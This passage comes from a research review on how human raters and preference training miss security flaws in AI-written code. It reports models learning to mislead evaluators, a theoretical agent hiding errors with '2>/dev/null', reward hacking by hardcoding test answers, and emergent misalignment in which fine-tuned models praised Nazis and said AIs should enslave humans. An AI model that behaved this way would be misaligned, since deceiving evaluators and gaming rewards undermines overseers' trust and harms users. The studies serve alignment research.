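Liu and colleagues gave the same pairs to AI models of the time. Mistral Large 2 scored 99.5% on security, Llama 3.1 405B 99.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98.1% and DeepSeek V2.5 97.3%. Llama 3.1 405B cost about a hundredth as much per pair as the three developers. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 71.3%, mostly because it repeatedly rated both programs as equally insecure. It did so for the `os.popen` pair because it wrongly treated `subprocess.run` as open to the same attack.

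The developers did better than the AI judges on correctness, however, scoring 84.9% against 68.9% for the best judge. The judges' mistakes about correctness often came from false claims about what the code did, which a developer could have checked by running it.

The comparison on security isn't quite fair to the developers. The prompt told the models to pick a winner, while the developers could call a tie. A tie earned half a point, the same as a random guess would on average, but forcing the developers to choose might have brought out weak hunches that were right. The repairs may also have left clues. A model could pick the repaired version without understanding the flaw if it recognized patterns typical of GPT-4o or tended to choose the program with more checks. Models trained on a lot of security advice also have an advantage in spotting well-known dangerous functions, such as `os.popen`.

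A judge's score also depends on the criterion it is given. The models received a security criterion with each of these pairs. When Liu and colleagues left the criterion blank for two small judges they had trained from Mistral models, the security score of one fell from 95.2% to 82.6%, and that of the other from 91.8% to 73.9%. A general criterion lowered the first judge's score only to 92.3% and left the second's at 91.8%. The researchers didn't report this test for the large models with scores above 97%, so it is unclear whether those scores would have fallen too.

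### What people find in code review

In code review, programmers read a colleague's change before it becomes part of the product. The task resembles rating, except that the reviewer usually sees one program instead of two. Researchers have also studied code review for much longer than rating.

*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a Berkeley dissertation on software vulnerabilities, describes a study of 30 people hired to search a web application for security flaws. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, and nobody found all of them. Most reviewers did poorly, the results varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. People who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, so part of the variation may have come from how willing each person was to report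 a suspected flaw.

Those reviewers knew they were looking for vulnerabilities. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when nobody mentions security. They asked 146 volunteers, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. For 80 participants, the code pasted an employee's ID into an SQL query, just as the user lookup does with a name. For the other 66, the code didn't check the range of a number, so an employee could gain something by entering a negative one.

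Of the 80 reviewers shown the SQL injection, 52 (65%) noticed it. Of the 66 shown the unchecked number, 14 (21%) noticed it, though the paper's text gives 18%. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug in both versions, and about half of each group found it, so a difference in effort probably doesn't explain the gap. Many of those who caught the injection said it was a common flaw and easy to spot. The unchecked number has no such familiar pattern, so a reviewer has to ask what a dishonest employee might type. In that respect it is closer to the invoice page.

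The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the injection and 7 more found the unchecked number. Sixty of the 146 people never found the vulnerability in their code. Eight of the people who missed the unchecked number had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) compared separate groups of reviewers, 150 people in all. The code they reviewed registered new users of a website and had two flaws. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated hash function that attackers can break quickly. One group received no special instructions, and another was told that the researchers were interested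 in security.

| Flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found after a prompt about security |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password in a log file (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 for passwords (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The 2021 prompted figures are totals for the same people after their second look, while the 2022 prompted figures come from a different group that had the instruction from the start.

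In the 2022 experiment, mentioning security roughly tripled detection of the MD5 flaw and raised detection of the logged password from almost nobody to nearly half of the participants. The paper's summary describes detection as eight times as likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

Two further groups also received a security checklist, which brought no significant improvement, even when it had only seven items and all of them applied to the code. This suggests that the instruction works mainly by directing attention, and that a reviewer who is already thinking about security gets little more from a list. One participant who had missed the logged password explained that they were "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security".

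But even with the instruction, 39% missed MD5 and 54% missed the logged password. The developers in CodePrefBench also knew they were judging security and still called most pairs a tie. Telling raters to consider security takes little effort and is well worth doing, but they would still miss many flaws.

### Programmers working with an assistant

A programmer who accepts an assistant's suggestion has also judged AI-written code. Two experiments from 2022 measured how secure the resulting programs were, and their conclusions differed.

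In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, five short security-related tasks. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, and the other 14 could not. The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. On the task of adding a student's name and age to a database, 36% of that group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with one of the 14 people without the assistant (7%).

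People with the assistant also rated their own answers as more secure, on average, on every task. Those whose answers were secure tended to trust the assistant less. One participant, asked to write a function that signs messages, got code from the assistant that was insecure and also failed to run because of a missing import. They fixed the import, wrote tests that checked only whether the code worked, and submitted the answer when the tests passed.

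The answer to the title's question is less certain than these results suggest. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the effect of the assistant just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). When they analyzed each task separately in the same way and corrected for having tested five, they found no significant effect on any of them.

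Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write functions for a shopping list in C. Half the students had a Codex-based assistant. The resulting paper, *Lost at C*, concluded that the assistant didn't raise the number of severe flaws per line by more than 10%. This result was statistically significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but fell just short of significance for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). In the assisted group, students wrote about 60% of the code and 63% of the flaws, so the assistant's lines were roughly as flawed as the students' own.

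The two results conflict less than they seem to. Perry and colleagues also set one task in C, the only one of their five in which the assistant did no clear harm. Their other tasks involved encryption, signatures, file access and databases, where a program can work even if it uses an unsafe library or pastes user input into a query. Their participants also had two hours, while those in the other study had two weeks. The effect of an assistant probably depends on the task, and neither experiment seems large enough to have measured it well.

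Codex is no longer in use, but newer work points in a similar direction. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, which was running on GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. Copilot helped the developers write working code but didn't significantly improve its security. The researchers had told all the participants that security would be evaluated, but only two mentioned it in their requests to Copilot, and many didn't realize that their finished code was insecure.

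*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) is based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers. It found that coding assistants produced plausible-looking code that left out protections unless the engineers explicitly asked for security.

These participants were all writing programs, so their results don't measure how often raters detect vulnerabilities. They do show that people will accept insecure code from an assistant if the code works, even when they know that security matters.

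### Who the raters are

Students, volunteers and freelancers may not resemble the people who produce real training data. The chip company NVIDIA has published a fairly full account of its own raters in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, 8,857 of them about code. The contractor Scale AI found and managed the coding raters, who needed work experience in software engineering. Three to five of them judged each pair independently, rating one response from "slightly better" to "much better" than the other and giving a reason in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use AI tools.

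Besides the general guidelines, the researchers told the coding raters to assess whether the code had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed established coding styles. Neither instruction would help a rater choose between the two versions of the user lookup. By contrast, Liu and colleagues removed all comments from their security pairs, reasoning that comments shouldn't affect the answer.

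The quality control can also discard the rating of the one person who notices a flaw. Suppose five people compare the two user lookups. Four slightly prefer the pasted query, perhaps because they find it easier to read, and answer −1. The fifth recognizes the SQL injection vulnerability and answers +3, meaning that the parameterized version is much better. The procedure keeps the three answers that agree most closely, all −1, and discards the +3. If there were only three raters and they answered −1, −1 and +3, the disagreement would be too large and the procedure would drop the pair from the dataset.

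Rules like these are meant to filter out careless raters, and they probably improve the data most of the time. They also help produce the high agreement that Wang and colleagues report for code (0.897, where 1 is perfect). But high agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because raters who all overlook the same flaw also agree.

Less is public about the raters at the largest AI companies. In 2025, Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, directly or through contractors. That shows the companies are willing to pay for expertise, but not whether the specialists who rate code know much about security or are told to look for vulnerabilities.

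### Four reasons raters miss vulnerabilities

A rater may lack the expertise to recognize a flaw, the time to find it, instructions to look for it, or the information needed to tell whether it is a flaw. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others.

Recognizing vulnerabilities takes security expertise, and general programming experience is a poor substitute. In the 2022 review experiment, 16 of the people who knew to look for security problems still missed MD5, and the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience. Perry and colleagues found that participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's answers to the database task, while the others copied 25%. General programming experience was not linked to success among the 30 hired reviewers at Berkeley, but it is the experience HelpSteer3 required of its coding raters.

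More time seems to help reviewers find flaws that they have to trace through the code. Reviewers in the 2022 experiment who took longer were more likely to find the logged password, which required following a query into an error message and then into a file. Time made no significant difference for MD5, which a reader either recognizes or doesn't. This evidence is only suggestive, because the people who took longer may simply have been more conscientious. *Lost at C* reports that three of its researchers needed 66 person-hours to search 63 short programs thoroughly for flaws, about an hour each, while the CodePrefBench developers spent nine minutes on a pair.

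When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about code review, most didn't immediately name security as something they focus on. Three of the reviewers who missed MD5 without a prompt said that finding it wasn't their responsibility, and one expected a separate security assessment. A rater whose guidelines cover comments and style could easily assume that security is someone else's job too.

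Even a security expert with plenty of time and clear instructions can lack the context needed to judge code. Suppose the expert compares two versions of the invoice page, one with the condition `owner_id = ?` and one without, and the request says only "show an invoice by its number". The version with the condition is right for customers, but it would be broken for the company's accountants, who need to open every invoice. If both versions lack the condition, nothing in the comparison prompts the expert to ask who will use the page. None of the code-review experiments above included a missing ownership check, so they don't measure how often people catch one.

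## Why does preference training miss what raters miss?

Preference training turns raters' choices into a reward, then adjusts the assistant so its answers get a higher reward. If raters noticed every vulnerability, the reward would be higher for secure code. A little algebra shows what happens when they notice only some.

### From detection probability to reward

Suppose raters compare the secure and vulnerable versions of the user lookup. A rater notices the SQL injection with probability d, the detection probability, and then always picks the secure version. A rater who doesn't notice it chooses for some other reason, such as layout, and picks the secure version with probability q. The secure version therefore wins a share P of the comparisons:

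P = d + (1 − d)q

If q is 0.5, P can't fall below 0.5, so missed flaws weaken the signal but don't reverse it. *Users as Annotators* (2025) similarly assumes that casual users might choose between two models with equal probability. But secure code often looks different from insecure code. It may be longer or fussier, like the parameterized query with its odd-looking `(name,)`. If that puts raters off, q is below 0.5. The examples here use q = 0.4. That figure and the values of d in the tables are invented for illustration.

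A reward model gives each answer a score, r. To relate scores to choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for comparing things in pairs. In the version that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m = r₁ − r₂

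Only the difference between the scores, the margin m, affects the prediction. Training looks for the margin that makes the raters' actual choices most probable. If s is the predicted chance that the secure version wins, the average loss is −P ln s − (1 − P) ln(1 − s). As m increases, this loss changes at the rate s − P, so it is lowest where s equals P. Solving for m gives

m = ln(P / (1 − P))

| Detection probability d | Secure version wins, P | Margin m |
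|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | −0.28 |

When detection drops from 90% to 20%, the margin shrinks by 97%. At 5% it is negative, so the reward model scores the vulnerable version higher, although no rater ever chose a flaw they had noticed. The break-even point is where P equals 0.5:

d = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

With q = 0.4, this is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. If raters notice the flaw less often than that, training favors it.

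Real detection rates fall on both sides of this point. In code-review experiments by Braz and colleagues, 65% of reviewers noticed an SQL injection without being prompted about security, 21% noticed an unchecked number and 3% noticed a password in a log file. With q = 0.4, those rates would give margins of 1.32, 0.10 and −0.33. These are not estimates for real training data, because reviewing one program isn't the same as rating two.

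The value of q is a bigger uncertainty, and it could well be above 0.5. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that the preferred answer is usually the longer one. If extra checks make code look thorough and q is 0.6, even a detection probability of 5% gives a margin of +0.49. None of the rating or review experiments described earlier measured q. Preference training can therefore create pressure against security, but nobody has shown how often it does.

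### What happens to ties

Raters who notice no flaw may also judge the two programs equally good. DPO in its original form requires a winner in every pair, so it cannot represent a tie, and developers commonly discard tied pairs.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes one such filter. Raters marked the answer they preferred as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta used only the pairs marked "significantly better" or "better", both for its reward model and for DPO. A rule like this would have discarded the 73.9% of security pairs that the developers in CodePrefBench called ties.

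Keeping the ties doesn't help security either. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added near-equal pairs to DPO training for translation and summarization, labeling one answer in each pair as the winner. The results got worse, and the trained models stayed closer to the model they started from. The researchers' explanation is that if raters are split 50/50 on a pair, ideal training leaves the relative odds of the two answers unchanged.

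They also built two variants of DPO that accept "tie" as a label, and these avoided the loss of quality. For a tied pair, the variants push the margin toward zero, which makes sense for two equally good translations. But if raters called the two user lookups a tie because they missed the SQL injection, the variants would train the assistant to treat the two as equally good, and could undo some of what it had learned from raters who noticed the vulnerability.

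Discarding weak preferences can help. A rater who recognizes an SQL injection will probably call the secure version much better, while a rater who just prefers the other layout may call it slightly better. With d = 0.05, 5 of every 100 choices are informed. If the developer keeps all 5 but only a fifth of the other 95 (19), the secure version wins all 5 informed choices and 40% of the 19, or 12.6 of the 24 comparisons kept. The margin rises from −0.28 to +0.10. This works only if raters feel less strongly about style than about security.

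For the earlier *Llama 2* (2023), Meta required a larger gap between the reward model's scores for two answers when raters strongly preferred one. This made the model more accurate on clearly different answers, but a larger required gap made it less accurate on similar ones. Two user lookups would count as similar whenever raters missed the flaw. Meta dropped the requirement for Llama 3.

### The pull of the reference model

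The developer next trains the assistant to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the frozen copy of the assistant from before this stage. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). For two answers to the same request, this means

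new odds = old odds × exp(m/β)

Chen, Malladi and colleagues derive the same result for DPO, so in theory it makes no difference whether the developer trains a separate reward model.

Suppose the assistant starts out writing the secure user lookup 70% of the time and the vulnerable one 30%, so the odds are 7 to 3.

| Detection probability d | Margin m | Secure after training, β = 1 | Secure after training, β = 0.1 |
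|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.75 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 72% | 84% |
| 0.05 | −0.28 | 64% | 12% |

With a margin of zero, the secure share would stay at 70% for any β, and the assistant would keep its habits from pretraining and fine-tuning. A small β means a weak penalty, so small margins in either direction have larger effects. Meta used β = 0.1 for Llama 3. At that setting, a margin of −0.28 would, in theory, cut the odds of secure code by a factor of about 17.

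*Broken by Default* (2026) describes a habit that seems to come from pretraining. C programs often multiply two numbers to calculate how much memory to request. If the product is too large for its integer type, it can wrap around to a small number, and the program then writes past the end of the memory it received. Most public C code doesn't check for this overflow, and the models in the study repeatedly omitted the check too. Explicitly telling them to guard against overflow had no measurable effect on these tasks. Yet when five models reviewed vulnerable code, they detected 70 of 89 flaws. These results would fit if later training had done little to correct the habit, but the study can't confirm that explanation because it didn't examine how developers had trained the models.

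Meta also used its reward model to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers from Llama 3 and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With this method, scoring vulnerable code slightly higher than secure code can do as much damage as scoring it much higher. Suppose ten answers differ only in which version of the lookup they contain, and each has a 30% chance of containing the vulnerable one. If the vulnerable version scores even slightly higher, a vulnerable answer is chosen whenever at least one of the ten has it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Real answers differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so the actual effect would be much weaker.

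### Where real training differs

The formulas describe perfect training on unlimited data, and real training falls well short of that. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that most of the preference-trained models they tested gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in less than 60% of pairs. On one dataset, Zephyr 7B, a small open model trained with DPO, ranked 54% of pairs correctly after the researchers adjusted for length, whereas perfect training would typically have reached 98%. DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ranking of two answers.

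The models were from 2023 and 2024, but the result is still a good reason not to take the drop from 70% to 12% literally. It also means an assistant that is much more likely to write insecure code than secure code may stay that way even when raters catch the flaw.

Real reward models also have to generalize from the text of the answers rather than learn a separate margin for every pair. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) points out that a handful of tokens usually determine whether a program has a vulnerability, so spreading the training signal over the whole program weakens what the model learns about the flaw. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports experiments in which pairs of answers of similar quality often failed to produce a useful reward model. The margin a model learns may therefore be smaller than the formula predicts, even with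 attentive raters. But generalization can also help. If a reward model learns to penalize pasted queries from the ratings of a few sharp-eyed raters, it may apply the penalty to pairs where everyone else missed the flaw.

Taking a majority vote among independent raters strengthens the preference for whichever version each rater is more likely to pick, so it makes the signal worse when that version is the insecure one. If three independent raters each pick the secure version with probability 0.43, it wins the vote only about 40% of the time, and the margin falls from −0.28 to −0.42.

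A single value of d also hides differences between flaws. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study a similar problem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where raters favor answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a reward model.) They prove that, under ideal conditions, the average reward gap between the two kinds of answer has the same sign as the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over the pairs, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones.

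For example, suppose there are ten equally common flaws, and raters notice one of them 90% of the time and each of the other nine 5% of the time. Suppose also that raters always prefer the secure program when they notice the flaw, and prefer it 40% of the time when they don't (q = 0.4). The vulnerable programs then win 52% of comparisons, yet the average reward margin slightly favors the secure programs, at +0.02. A developer who looked only at that average might think the reward was harmless, but the assistant would learn to avoid one flaw and favor the other nine.

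Shapira and colleagues also show that only mixed pairs, here one secure answer and one vulnerable one, can create the gap. If an assistant writes the secure version with probability p, two independent answers form a mixed pair with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 42% for the user lookup with p = 0.7, but only 9.5% for the invoice page if the assistant leaves out the ownership check 95% of the time, so raters have the fewest chances to correct the flaws the assistant makes most consistently.

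Their experiments support the claim that a biased reward leads to biased behavior. The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The experiments did not involve code, but the same method could measure whether a reward model gives higher scores to code with a particular vulnerability. *Themis* (2026) includes a benchmark that scores reward models on security separately from functional correctness, in eight programming languages, which would let a developer look for the problem before training an assistant.

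### Why unit tests have the same blind spot

Test-based reinforcement learning uses no raters, but ordinary unit tests don't distinguish the two user lookups either. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) defines the functional reward as the fraction of tests passed. Both lookups pass the ordinary tests, so both get a reward of 1 and the margin between them is zero. Even perfect training then leaves the odds of secure code unchanged, because it multiplies them by exp(0/β), which is 1 for any β.

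During training, though, updates can favor whichever version was already more common, as in the earlier example with eight attempts. In a toy model with one adjustable number for each version and no penalty for moving away from the reference model, each step changes the log-odds between two passing versions in proportion to the difference between their probabilities. An assistant that usually omits the ownership check would omit it slightly more often after each step, because most of the rewarded programs lack it. This shift stops once every attempt passes the tests.

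Meta's account of Llama 3 describes careful checks on the code used in training, but none for vulnerabilities. The company generated about a million coding dialogues for fine-tuning and kept only those whose code passed a parser, a linter (a tool that flags simple mistakes and poor style) and unit tests. The model wrote the tests, and when its code failed, it could change either the code or the tests. For other coding examples, earlier versions of Llama 3 judged the code for correctness and style.

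*SecureCodeRL* gives security its own term, which makes up 40% of the reward. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a training method that rewards code for avoiding vulnerabilities, as judged by another model. Removing that reward sharply reduced the share of safe programs, while functionality recovered. This suggests that such a term accounts for most of the improvement in security. A reward from exploit tests could also distinguish between the two lookups.

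### Training can select for flaws that are hard to see

If raters score secure and vulnerable code about equally, preference training puts little or no pressure on the assistant to write secure code, and if they score the vulnerable version higher, training pushes the assistant toward it. Training can also make the remaining flaws harder to find, even as the code becomes more secure overall.

Suppose an assistant writes a program securely 70% of the time, with an obvious flaw 20% of the time and with a subtle flaw 10% of the time. Raters notice the obvious flaw with probability 0.9 and the subtle one with probability 0.05. With q = 0.4 and β = 1, ideal training would have this effect:

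| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 70% | 82.8% |
| Obvious flaw | 20% | 1.5% |
| Subtle flaw | 10% | 15.7% |
| All vulnerable programs | 30% | 17.2% |
| Programs in which a rater would notice the flaw | 18.5% | 2.1% |

If the same raters checked the results, they would find almost 90% fewer flaws than before, but the true number would have fallen by less than half. Nine in ten of the remaining flaws would be subtle.

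The subtle flaw can become more common even when raters slightly favor code without it. If raters noticed it 20% of the time, its frequency would still rise from 10% to about 11.5%. As the assistant stops writing the obvious flaw, its other outputs become more likely, including code with the subtle flaw.

None of this requires the assistant to intend to deceive. In some settings, though, hiding a problem earns a higher reward than fixing it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a theoretical example in which an AI agent installs software and a human evaluator sees only a log of the output. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to a command, which discards its error messages. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a missing message, hiding the error is the agent's best policy under the learned reward.

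### An experiment with ten student evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes it harder for people to recognize wrong programs. They used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

In a pilot study, evaluators mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated this behavior with a reward of 1 for passing the two simplest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgments almost as closely as evaluators' judgments correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63). They then used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model that they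 had already fine-tuned on correct APPS solutions.

Ten computer science or electronic engineering students evaluated programs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments.

Training barely improved the programs, but the share that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both the original and trained models got wrong, evaluators accepted 29.6% of the original model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with so few people the result was only just statistically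 significant (p = 0.049).

The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the original model's passed 58.3%. The evaluator spotted the mistake in the original model's program, which had a clear structure, but accepted the trained model's program after it passed all the tests the evaluator had written.

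This roughly matches what the calculation with obvious and subtle flaws predicts. The reward removed programs that failed simple tests, and the evaluators also relied on simple tests, so the remaining mistakes were ones that such tests don't catch. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model to pass all the APPS tests, correctness improved and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong programs than after training on two tests.

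The paper's broader claim, that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, is in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR 2026) reported major bugs in the original paper's code. The worst affected its other task, answering questions about long stories. The reward models weren't given the story, so they couldn't judge whether an answer was right. The model in training was given such a short excerpt that it lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions.

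Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the question-answering experiments, supplying the full stories and replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign of the reward hacking seen in the original setup. When they withheld the stories again and kept Llama 3.1, the model learned little, but reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. So at least part of the original result depended on details other than the missing text. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

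Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming experiment either, but they found a milder version of the same problem in it. The experiment's code cut off between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. They suggest that the token limit may have encouraged programs dense enough to fit, which would be an innocent explanation for the loss of readability.

The length limits probably don't explain most of the increase in evaluators' errors. It seems likely that the model trained on all the tests had the same limits, and if so, they alone can't account for the large difference between the two training runs. But nobody has repeated the experiment without the limits, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

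Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information. That is reasonable to study, but according to Chandna and colleagues, the paper never mentioned this design choice. The reply also doesn't establish how much the length limits affected the programming result.

Neither paper measured security. APPS problems ask for a program that reads input and prints an answer, with no private records to protect. The evaluators could have caught the wrong programs with harder tests of the same kind, but such tests wouldn't work for the invoice page.

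## What else changes in a model trained on insecure code?

Insecure code that raters approve by mistake may also change how an assistant answers questions unrelated to programming. Experiments since 2025 have found that training a model on insecure code can have this effect.

### Harmful answers from a coding dataset

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short coding exchanges. In each one, a user asks for simple Python code, and the assistant supplies code with a vulnerability without warning the user. For example, when a user building a telehealth app wants to receive patients' insurance details, the assistant's code loads them with `marshal.loads`, a function documented as unsafe for data from untrusted sources.

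The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025), a talk by one of them, includes some of the answers. When asked for three thoughts about humans and AI, the model wrote that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. In other answers, it expressed admiration for Nazis or gave dangerous advice. The training data contained no examples like these. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

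*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to eight test questions 20% of the time. The rate rose to 65% when the questions were formatted to resemble the coding data. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked those eight questions afterwards because they had produced interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

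The effect also varies a lot between models. Evans reported higher rates for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they tested, only the two largest instruction-tuned ones showed it in both training runs. None of the 12 below 200 billion parameters showed it consistently. Yet *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) reports 29.5% misaligned answers from gpt-oss-20b, which is a tenth of that size, after training on the same 6,000 examples. Differences in training settings and test questions probably matter as much as size.

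### The same code with an innocent request

For one of their two kinds of control model, Betley and colleagues kept the users' requests and replaced the answers with secure code. That model gave almost no misaligned answers, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause misalignment.

For the other control, they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a class on secure programming. This model also gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, although it had learned to write the same flawed code. Training on flawed code therefore can't by itself explain the misaligned answers.

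The researchers' explanation is that the request changes what the answer implies about its writer. A helpful assistant might write vulnerable code for a teacher, but one that gives it to a beginner without mentioning the vulnerabilities looks malicious. More generally, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant.

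A dataset of insecure code might be stronger evidence of a malicious writer than a careless one, even though most insecure code comes from careless programmers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a malicious writer produces insecure code 90% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time. Ten insecure answers in a row are then 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as probable from the malicious writer, which is enough to outweigh a large difference in how common the two are. If only one answer in ten is insecure, the mixture is about 13 million times as probable from the careless writer. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but if the theory is roughly right, the share of flawed answers should matter a great deal.

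Some evidence from inside the models supports the theory. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) broke GPT-4o's internal activity into features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

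Other results fit the persona explanation less well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some misalignment in GPT-4.1 by training it on odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, in which it is hard to see malicious intent. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they found that questions whose internal representations were closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm).

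Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching control dataset, then asked the usual questions with a note that the user was preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while a model trained on secure code gave almost none. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. The user's stated purpose clearly matters, but in GPT-4.1 an innocent purpose partly confined misalignment to similar contexts instead of preventing it.

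### Inoculation prompting

If an innocent explanation in the request limits the damage, as the teaching control suggests, a developer could add one to the training data. Inoculation prompting does this with an instruction that asks for or describes the bad behavior. The developer includes the instruction during training and removes it when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every insecure-code example. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this cut misaligned answers from about 20% to about 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. A more specific instruction, which told the model that its code often had a subtle error, also worked. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned code but not errors did not work, so the meaning of the added text matters. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts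 less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

However, the models trained with the "evil" instruction still wrote insecure code after the instruction was removed. The researchers suspect this is because the instruction addressed malice and not the coding flaw. This kind of inoculation may protect a model's other behavior, but it doesn't stop the model from writing insecure code.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used an instruction that asked for the unwanted behavior itself. They trained a small model on programs that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed answer, and the training requests asked for exactly that kind of program. Given ordinary requests afterwards, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without the instruction. The method also worked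 when half the training programs were correct, and adding such instructions to clean data did not significantly reduce performance on the tasks.

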